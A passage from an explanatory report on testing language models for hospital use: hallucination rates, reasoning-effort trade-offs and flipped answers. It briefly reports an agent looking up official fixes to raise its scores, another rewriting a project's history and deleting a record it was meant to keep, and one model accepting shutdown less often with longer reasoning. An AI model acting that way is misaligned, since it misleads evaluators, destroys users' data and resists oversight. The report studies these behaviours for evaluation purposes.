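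Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. This matters to a hospital that wants a model to read scans, because a longer chain of thought works from what the model took from the picture. If the model missed a faint line at the edge of a lung, more reasoning is unlikely to recover it. But the test used pictures of things like mugs and neon signs, and a system trained on chest scans may have quite different weaknesses. The hospital needs its own version of the test, with groups of images made from one scan by slightly changing its brightness, crop or rotation.

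A random set of easy questions would give higher scores, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they also looked for failures that would seem absurd to a human. This selection makes the test useful for comparing models and finding weak areas, but not for estimating how often models fail on easy questions in general.

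### Statements the source does not support

Hallucination is the usual term for a plausible but unsupported statement. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured it in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation began with one of 950 questions, and a separate model asked two follow-up questions. The researchers told the models being tested to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then picked claims from each answer, looked up the cited sources, including the full text where it could, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, where answers rarely cite anything, the judge marked a whole response as wrong if it contained an invented package, import or function.

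The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims for some of the models Fan and colleagues tested, rounded to whole numbers. For programming, it shows the percentage of hallucinated responses instead.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
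| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Average error rates fall steadily with model size, and they fall again from GPT-5 to its successor. The results on medical guidelines are less regular. GPT-5 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and reasoning did not help GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 clearly improved on GPT-5. A hospital that looked only at the averages would have expected fewer errors from paying for GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, but would have seen no improvement on medical guidelines.

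Web search halved the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, a larger reduction than moving up to it from Haiku, the smallest Claude model. This fits the earlier point that capability does not supply missing information. With search, however, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming.

On research questions, search cut the share of claims from Claude Opus 4.5 with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had content that the cited source did not support. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search, that share was 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn papers' titles much better than their details because titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text. They also found that models usually declined to answer questions about things that do not exist but tended to guess about obscure things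 that do.

The models in the table are about a year old, and later ones probably do better. Queen and Zou's results suggest that the improvement is greater for invented citations, which they list as expired, than for errors in niche subjects, which have only weakened. Checking that a cited guideline exists now catches the rarer error, and a clinician has to open the guideline to find the more common one. Fan and colleagues also chose difficult questions, so an ordinary question should produce fewer errors. The model they used as a judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. Each rate is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, which is small compared with the gaps between most of the models.

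Progress on hallucination also varies across tests. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a simulated world in which the right answers are known. On its hardest cases, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, hallucinated 15.5% of the time, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning. This is weak evidence that newer models are worse, because the differences are small and several models did badly on these cases. But it shows that a much newer model can fail to improve on a particular kind of error.

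Models also still do worse in long conversations, though this weakness has partly shrunk. In most of the subjects Fan and colleagues tested, hallucinations became more common in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in the first answer appeared again later. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes tests by Philippe Laban and colleagues, who split one task over several messages instead of giving all the information at once. Performance fell by 39% in older models and 33% in newer ones. Hospital staff often learn about a patient piece by piece, so a test that always supplies a complete record will make the model look better than it is in use.

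### Judging which research is worth doing

For some decisions, nobody learns the right answer for years, if ever. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, tested one such decision by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of the two was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time. Picking at random would give 50%, and the paper estimates that a human expert would agree 77% of the time.

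Newer models did not improve on this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored below it. By then, AI had solved open mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A ranking based largely on mathematics, programming and science questions would have predicted the opposite.

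With only 92 pairs, a model that picked at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result in August is therefore at the edge of the range expected from chance, and a score a few points below half does not mean that a model prefers bad proposals. The results give no sign that newer models are better at this kind of judgment, but they cannot establish that newer models are worse. The experts also disagreed with each other, so even a model with excellent judgment would differ from their labels on some pairs.

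Better tests of judgment cost more because they need experts' time. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts tried each task, with the same computing budget and coding model as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the standard. A hospital that wants a model to choose between treatment plans would similarly need several clinicians to judge each case independently to find out whether the model chooses well.

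### Testing the exact model under consideration

Because the errors change unevenly, a deployer should list the weaknesses that could cause harm in its setting and test the model it intends to use for each one. For a system that reads chest scans and drafts reports, the list might include missing a small lung collapse, changing its reading when the image is slightly rotated, citing a guideline for a claim the guideline does not contain, and agreeing with a doctor's tentative guess. Published studies can suggest weaknesses to include, but their error rates apply only to the models tested.

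Those models are often old by the time anyone reads the study. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, found one paper accepted three days before publication whose newest model was about 287 days old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper that compared students with "generative AI" but used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A hospital would be wrong to reject a current model because of that paper, or to accept one because an older version had passed.

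The old and new models should face the same cases under the same instructions. For example, *NIBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on brain-imaging research, gave two older and two newer models the same three questions, ran each model three times on each question, and marked every claim on which the newer model had improved or got worse. It also ran each model without the data to see how much the model could get right by guessing from general knowledge. A hospital could do the same by removing the scan and leaving the doctor's note. If the model still gives mostly right answers, the test is not measuring whether it can read a scan.

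Individual cases matter because a lower error rate can hide new errors. Suppose the current model makes 30 errors on 1,000 scans and its replacement makes 20. The replacement may have corrected 25 of the original errors, repeated 5 and made 15 new ones. If those 15 are large collapses that the current model detects and the replacement misses, the upgrade could do more harm than good, even though the error rate has fallen by a third.

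Cost is rarely a reason to skip these tests. Parikh's single-turn and conversational tests cost a median of three cents per model, although checking scans takes radiologists' time and costs far more. Parikh warns that providers update models without notice and that a fixed public test can end up in a model's training data. The deployer should therefore keep some test cases private, record the exact version, effort setting and tools with each result, and rerun the tests whenever any of those three change.

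## Finding the reasoning effort at which accuracy peaks

Once a hospital has chosen a model, it has to decide how long the model should reason. The most reliable way is to run the same cases several times at every effort level and compare accuracy, lost right answers and cost separately for easy and hard cases. Published results can help a hospital decide what to measure, but they cannot replace this test, because more effort helps some models and harms others, sometimes on the same task.

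### What a low limit hides

The best evidence for more effort comes from *More compute, more capability* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI gave AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, far more tokens than tests usually allow. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only once the limit reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Newer models gained more than older ones, so testing with a low limit understates the progress between them.

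The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would take to do it. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the failures look like a lack of ability. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

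These figures do not carry over directly to reading scans. AISI's limits cover everything an agent does, including failed attempts, so they differ from an effort setting. AISI's agents could also see whether an attack had worked and try again, whereas a model reading a scan gets no such signal, and the hospital may not learn the right answer for days. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. This fits the results in *WybeCoder* (2026), where models wrote programs with computer-checkable proofs and kept improving over several orders of magnitude of computation.

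### Simple tasks that get worse with more reasoning

Accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks that show this pattern in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Another version distracts the model with snippets of Python code.

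Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled set-up, they told the model to use all of a set number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In the natural set-up, they set no target, collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the longest.

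Claude Opus 4 counted almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning in both set-ups. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural set-up when there were five distractors, but not in the controlled one. The researchers ran a compressed copy of R1, which may partly explain its low starting accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, although it also wrote less on this task. Many of the longer chains of thought considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use them.

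o3 had a different weakness. One prompt states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles a famous puzzle called the birthday paradox, and models tended to apply the solution they had learned for it. In the controlled set-up, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, probably because the puzzle became harder to recognise. The medical equivalent might be a scan request worded like a textbook case of something the patient does not have.

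A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely fixed this. Most models then predicted equally well at every reasoning length, though o3-mini still got worse. A hospital can easily run a similar test by including a few cases with confirmed diagnoses in the prompt and checking whether the effect of reasoning effort changes.

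The last main task was a set of 200 logic puzzles, in which the model works out from a list of clues who lives where or owns what. The table shows how accuracy changed with longer reasoning for three of the nine models. "Unclear" means the changes were too noisy to classify.

| Task | Set-up | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability statements | Controlled | Falls | Flat | Flat |
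| Counting, with probability statements | Natural | Falls | Flat | Falls |
| Counting, with Python code | Controlled | Falls | Rises | Flat |
| Counting, with Python code | Natural | Falls | Flat | Unclear |
| Grades, without examples | Controlled | Falls | Unclear | Falls |
| Grades, without examples | Natural | Unclear | Flat | Unclear |
| Logic puzzles | Controlled | Rises | Unclear | Unclear |
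| Logic puzzles | Natural | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every reasoning length. It also barely declined with longer reasoning on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, an older set that large models struggle with. A deployer who checked only these tests would therefore have seen no problem.

When asked how it felt about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 also chose the accepting answer less often with longer reasoning, falling from 60% to 47%. o3 chose it slightly more often, rising from 72% to 76%. Most of the 15 behaviour tests that Gema and colleagues ran showed flat or noisy results, so this is not a general effect, but it is a reason to test behaviour at the effort level the hospital will use.

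### Whether length causes the errors

A model that gets confused by a question may both reason for longer and answer wrongly. Long reasoning would then be a symptom of the confusion rather than the cause of the error, and cutting it short would not help. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) supports this concern, finding that models write more on the problems they get wrong more often.

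The natural set-up cannot rule this out. Comparing five answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but one attempt may have gone wrong early, and that attempt would tend to be both the longest and the incorrect one.

The controlled set-up answers the objection because Gema and colleagues grouped the answers by how much reasoning they had asked for. A confused attempt that runs long stays in its original group, so it cannot make the long-reasoning group look worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task still declined in this set-up, so asking for more reasoning did cause the errors there. The instruction to use every token might have pushed the model to find a use for irrelevant text. But the Claude models also got worse on the probability version of the task in a third set-up, where the prompt gave a budget and said the model did not need to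 use all of it.

DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% appears only in the natural set-up, so its cause is still unclear. The logic puzzle results fit the confusion explanation even better. All nine models were less accurate in their longer answers when they chose the length themselves, yet four of them did better when asked to reason more. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that models are bad at deciding how long to reason, but confusion would produce the same pattern.

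The models in these tests are now more than a year old. *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026) reused the natural set-up on other tests. When the prompt contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate for every model and every test. Without it, accuracy fell with length on two tests and rose on two. Because the method was the same, confusion could explain these results too. Newer studies mostly set the effort level in advance, which avoids the problem, but few add distractors to the prompt. Hospital records are full of old notes and unrelated findings, so the hospital's own test should include such material.

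### Right answers lost during longer reasoning

An answer flip occurs when a model changes its answer as it reasons for longer, and it is harmful when a right answer becomes wrong. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) counted flips in two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They forced each model to reason for a set length, from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait", and when it reached the limit, they made it answer.

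On 60 math competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B made more helpful flips than harmful ones until about 7,000 tokens, after which harmful flips were more common. For s1-32B, the change came at about 5,000 tokens. On a second set of problems with difficulty ratings, harmful flips began to outnumber helpful ones at about 2,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 8,000 on the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 randomly chosen harmful flips. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one case, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, concluded that it must have overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. In another 16, it tried a different valid method but made a mistake carrying it out. In the remaining 10, the text became repetitive and drifted to a wrong answer. Adding "Wait" may itself have prompted the model to question its work.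 As a check, the researchers note that answers that ran long without any forcing were also less accurate, but most of those answers came from harder problems, which could explain the lower accuracy.

The figure of 7,000 tokens is uncertain because the flip counts do not match the accuracy scores. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues report 79 harmful flips and 24 helpful ones for DeepSeek-R1-32B. That is a net loss of 55 right answers on a set of only 60 problems, yet accuracy fell by just 0.9 percentage points, or about half a problem. Measured by accuracy, the peak is at about 12,000 tokens. On a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. The hand check is good evidence that models do abandon right answers, but the results are too unreliable to set a limit for other models.

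Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the same effect in questions about images. They cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Reasoning past the first right answer was merely wasteful if the final answer was still right, but harmful if it was wrong. The harmful kind occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended questions. Stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average.

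No hospital could achieve that gain, since it would need to know the right answer to know when to stop the model. The method also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should produce more harmful cases on multiple-choice questions, where guesses succeed more often, but they found fewer. In the 4,842 harmful cases they examined, most errors came from faulty logic or reinterpreting the image, and few from arithmetic. The risk for a hospital is that a model correctly identifies a collapsed lung, then continues reasoning and reinterprets the edge of the lung as a skin fold.

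### How effort affects models released in 2026

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models at almost every effort level they offered, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of agent tasks. More effort usually improved accuracy on the mathematics and science questions. On the mathematics, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 76% at low effort to 97% at xhigh. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to improve because it already scored 97% at low effort.

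Results on the agent tasks were less regular. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, so chance could explain some of the losses. On another set of tasks, which they ran four times at each level, losses continued at rates comparable to chance. This weakens the claim that extra effort itself makes the model lose right answers. But a patient gets only one answer, and a wrong one does the same harm whether it resulted from extra effort or chance.

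More effort can also raise a score without improving the reasoning. In a set of 44 software tasks, the project's history contained the official fix. Sol looked up the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh, and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59% of the tasks at both effort levels. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing a model on records that still contain the radiologist's final report.

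The company FutureSearch compared effort levels on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a data set or verifying a claim. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) presents the first results, and a follow-up, *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (2026), adds Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high |
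|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 |

Mühlbacher suggests that the hard part of web research is finding information, and that models with more time to reason tend to doubt good early findings and pursue minor sources. The Claude 4.6 models seem to use the time better. However, the results have no error margins, and most of the differences are two points or less. Chance could produce differences that small on about 150 tasks. The gain for Sonnet 4.6 is the most convincing. All five models are now several generations old.

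Tests later in the year found similar splits. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models to work out from images what was happening inside a physical device. On the same 200 questions, moving from low to high effort raised an OpenAI Sol model's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered a Google Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied by device. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material. Each device had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions.

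*Argo-Bench* (2026) tested agents on company data and found that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Some other models' scores dipped by less than two points, within the margin of error. One of them, Qwen 3.8 Max, sometimes ran out of room for text, which happens sooner with longer reasoning. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found that effort added only 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 on a test of word meanings, but more than seven for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano. More effort does little for a strong model on tasks it already does well, though it may help a weaker model catch up a little.

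Reasoning effort may help least with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models 85 problems that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting many objects. GPT-5.5 got 2.4% right with reasoning turned off and 10.6% at xhigh, at nearly a hundred times the cost. The researchers concluded, in line with *Humanity's First Exam*, that the models had plenty of reasoning steps but failed to get the right information out of the image. If a model misses small lung collapses at every effort level, the hospital needs a different model or a sharper image.

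### Agents that deliberate while the situation changes

In a hospital or on a road, the situation keeps changing while a model reasons. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested the effect of this with the video game League of Legends, which kept running while the model thought. Each of the 36 tasks had a time limit, and two experienced players had shown that all were possible. GPT-6 Astra completed nine at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. At high effort it took about 17 seconds per response instead of 7, and gave only 27 responses per task instead of 44. By the time it acted, the enemy had sometimes moved or the fight had ended.

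Yu ran each task once per level, so a difference of three tasks is weak evidence by itself. But neither of the other two models did better at high effort than at low. A car at 100 km/h travels about 200 metres during a 7-second delay and about 470 metres during a 17-second delay, so no setting would make such a model suitable for steering. A model that sorts urgent scans has more time, but the test results should still include its delay.

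Agents can also waste effort by repeating checks. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 made an average of 6.6 checks at its lowest effort and 12.3 at its highest on command-line tasks that it solved at both levels, so the extra checks didn't change the outcome. Extra work can also do damage. On a task to remove sensitive information from a software project, the open model GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that it was supposed to preserve.

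Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, estimated how much of an agent's reasoning is unnecessary. They had a separate model mark text that seemed to add nothing, such as a plan the agent had already written, and deleted it while the agent worked. This removed 41% to 46% of the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open model, and its results stayed largely the same. But the marking was not always right. On one set of short tasks, deleting the marked text from the agent's first step lowered its success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks that had succeeded before now failed, and none that had failed now succeeded. Some text that looks unnecessary at the start of a task may be useful planning.

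### Reasoning too little

The opposite error, reasoning too little on a hard case, can reduce accuracy far more. In the results from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-32B got 37.8% of the competition problems right at 2,000 tokens, 55.8% at its peak and 54.9% at the longest length. Stopping far too early therefore lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with about one point for going on too long. On the science questions, the losses were 14 and 2.5 points. These are hard questions, which suit longer reasoning, and going on too long could be the larger error on a hospital's routine cases.

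*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found a similar gap in agents. When conditions changed during a series of five tasks with unfamiliar tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 1.25 tasks at low effort and 4.90 at high effort. The number of tokens per completed task hardly changed, because the extra reasoning prevented failed searches. Sun and colleagues compared reasoning levels on command-line tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level. With reasoning off, the model needed 21.5 calls and cost more than four times as much as at low effort, where it needed 5.4.

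A long answer can still contain too little reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises research on "underthinking", in which a model drops a promising line of thought too early and starts another. Wrong answers there contained 225% more tokens than right ones and more than five times as many changes of approach. More effort might give such a model time to finish a line of thought, or it might produce more false starts. Token counts don't show which is happening, so someone has to read a sample of the chains of thought, if they are available.

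Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, had GPT-4.1 label whether small open models working as agents reasoned too much, too little or about right on each attempt. Every attempt labeled as too little reasoning ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. But they also capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, and one model hit the cap on 164 of 165 tasks in a difficult test. A judge would naturally label an answer that breaks off as too little reasoning, so some of these failures came from the cap and would disappear with a higher one.

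### Running the test at a hospital

The hospital first has clinicians sort its test scans into easy and hard ones, before any model sees them. Using the length of the model's reasoning to measure difficulty would bring the confusion problem back. The scans should come with the irrelevant details found in a real record, but without anything that reveals the answer.

The hospital then runs every scan at every effort level, including with reasoning turned off if the model allows it. Testing only the lowest and highest levels is risky because accuracy does not always change smoothly with effort. On the corrected software tasks from Sun and colleagues, an open model called Inkling solved 43% with reasoning off, 25% at low effort and 55% at maximum. The hospital should keep the instructions, images, tools and length limit the same throughout. For each run, it records the answer, the time taken,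 the number of tokens used and whether the model returned a blank.

The token counts show how much reasoning each effort level produced. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the effort setting changed the length of reasoning only slightly on most of its tasks. The level names are also a poor basis for comparing models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning length at the highest level ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2.

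Repeated runs are necessary because answers also change by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of reading a certain kind of scan correctly each time. If the hospital runs the model twice on a scan at the same effort level, the chance that the first reading is right and the second is wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Over 1,000 such scans, the hospital would see about 90 apparent harmful flips with no change in effort. Real errors tend to cluster on particular scans, so the number is usually lower. The hospital can measure it by comparing runs at the same level, and only flips beyond that number are evidence against the higher effort.

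The table shows invented results for 800 easy scans and 200 hard ones, with five runs per scan at each level of reasoning effort. A scan counts as an error if the model gets it wrong in at least three of the five runs. The columns for lost and corrected answers compare each level with the one above it in the table.

| Effort | Errors on easy scans | Errors on hard scans | All errors | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Minutes per scan |
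|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 30 | 34 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| High | 6 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Max | 10 | 13 | 23 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Accuracy across all scans peaks at high effort, but easy scans do best at low or medium effort. Hard scans keep improving up to the maximum, though only slightly at the end. Using low effort for easy scans and maximum effort for hard ones would leave 17 errors instead of 20. That works only if the hospital can tell easy scans from hard ones before the model answers, and Sun and colleagues found that models are poor at choosing their own effort level from a description of the task.

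The hospital also has to check that the peak is not due to chance. Going from low to medium effort corrected 14 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would happen about 1.5% of the time, so medium is probably better than low. Going from medium to high corrected 10 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. A split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so it is unclear whether high is better than medium. Adding more hard scans would be the quickest way to find out, because most of the changes happen on those scans.

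As when it replaces a model, the hospital should also check how serious the lost answers are. If the six answers lost at high effort include two on scans with large collapses, and the ten corrected ones are all false alarms, medium effort is safer. The hospital should list separately the scans on which the five runs disagree, since a patient will get only one of those answers. Even the best level in the table makes errors on 2% of scans, which is right at the limit the hospital set when it counted one error as being as bad as 50 deferrals. To stay safely below that limit, the system would have to pass some of its least certain scans to a radiologist. That works only if its stated confidence can be trusted at the chosen level of effort.

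## Why longer reasoning can make answers worse

Testing a model at several effort levels can show a hospital where accuracy peaks but not why it then falls, and the remedy depends on the cause. If mistakes build up from one step to the next, the model should take fewer steps. If repeated runs give different answers, the hospital can run the model several times and use the most common answer. If the model loses track of a long series of changes, an ordinary program can do the tracking instead. Irrelevant details in the prompt, which misled models in the fruit-counting tests, are a separate cause.

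Hu and colleagues call it a consistent finding that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a "critical length" at which accuracy peaked on a range of logic and state-tracking tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found the same curve in three families of reasoning models that chose their own length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same question on mathematics tests. The answer with the shortest reasoning was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a random one, while the longest did clearly worse. These results don't identify the cause. Harder questions may explain part of the pattern, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) suggests, and confused attempts may explain the rest.

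### Mistakes that add up over the steps

Splitting a task into steps makes each step easier, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Their test case is a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, which has six additions. A model can work through it in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three. Accuracy with N steps is:

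A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

At each of the N steps, the model may pick out the wrong piece of the sum, with probability T/C, or add it up wrongly, with probability T/(N × M). T is the number of additions in the whole sum, and C is the longest sum that the model's training covered. M measures capability, as the number of additions in one step at which the model always fails. α is a constant that does not depend on N. The answer is right only if every step is right, so the formula raises the chance of a correct step to the power N.

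Suppose α is 1, C is 500, and a model with M = 20 splits 20 additions into four steps of five. The model picks the right piece 96% of the time and adds it correctly 75% of the time, so each step succeeds 72% of the time and all four succeed 27% of the time. The table shows the results for other numbers of steps, a shorter sum and a more capable model.

| Steps | 20 additions, M = 20 | 10 additions, M = 20 | 20 additions, M = 40 |
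|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 54.5% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 54.1% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| 20 | 15.8% | 40.2% | 26.6% |

Wu and colleagues also derive the best length directly:

N* = T × Z / (M × (Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is one branch of the Lambert W function, the inverse of w × e^w. For the first column, Z is about −1.31 and the best length is 4.2 steps. The best lengths for the other two columns are 2.8 and 2.1 steps.

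The best length rises with difficulty because a longer sum split into the same number of steps has more additions in each, which makes further splitting worth the risk. In the example, it rises by less than the difficulty does because every step risks picking the wrong piece, and that risk is higher in a longer sum. The steps therefore grow from 3.5 additions each to 4.8. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on big steps, so it gains less from splitting them, but its risk of picking the wrong piece stays the same. Doubling M therefore halves the best length.

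The percentages are low because, in this simple version, splitting removes only some of the addition errors. Even with unlimited steps and no risk of picking the wrong piece, the accuracy in the first column could not exceed 37%. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve, not to the accuracy of a real model. Wu and colleagues prove that very long chains still fail under more general assumptions about the errors.

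Their experiments agree with the formula. They trained small GPT-2 language models on such sums and controlled how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps and 68% with 24 steps. Models with more layers did best with fewer steps. On hard competition mathematics, the best length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for one with 72 billion. The mathematics result is weaker evidence, because it rests on 30 questions per model and some of the longest solutions may have been confused attempts. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes the same prediction about capable models from a separate theory.

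A hospital that moves to a more capable model should therefore include lower effort levels in its new test instead of carrying over the old setting. But the formula may exaggerate the harm from long reasoning in current models, because it assumes a model can't recover from a mistake. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as another way of splitting up a task. If a model often catches its own mistakes, errors should build up more slowly, which may partly explain why AISI's agents kept improving over millions of tokens.

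### Answers that spread out between runs

Another explanation is that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more random. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, represent answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread s, and the reward for an answer forms another bell curve with width w, highest at the right answer. If d is the distance between the two centres, the average reward is:

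exp(−d² / (2(w² + s²))) / √(2π(w² + s²))

Suppose w is 1 and the model's typical answer is a distance d of 3 units from the right one. With a spread s of 0.5, the answers almost never reach the target and the average reward is 0.010. With a spread of 2.8, more of them land near it and the reward rises to 0.081. With a spread of 10, most answers fall far away on either side and the reward drops to 0.038. Ghosal and colleagues call the gain the coverage effect and the loss the dilution effect. Setting the slope of the formula to zero shows that the reward peaks where w² + s² = d². If the typical answer is already right, d is 0 and any extra spread lowers the reward, which falls from 0.357 to 0.134 to 0.040 across the same three spreads.

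If this explanation is right, answers to the same question should vary more as reasoning gets longer. Accuracy should fall from the start on cases the model usually gets right, but may rise for a while by luck on cases it consistently gets wrong. Ghosal and colleagues call these early gains an illusion because the model has not become better at reasoning.

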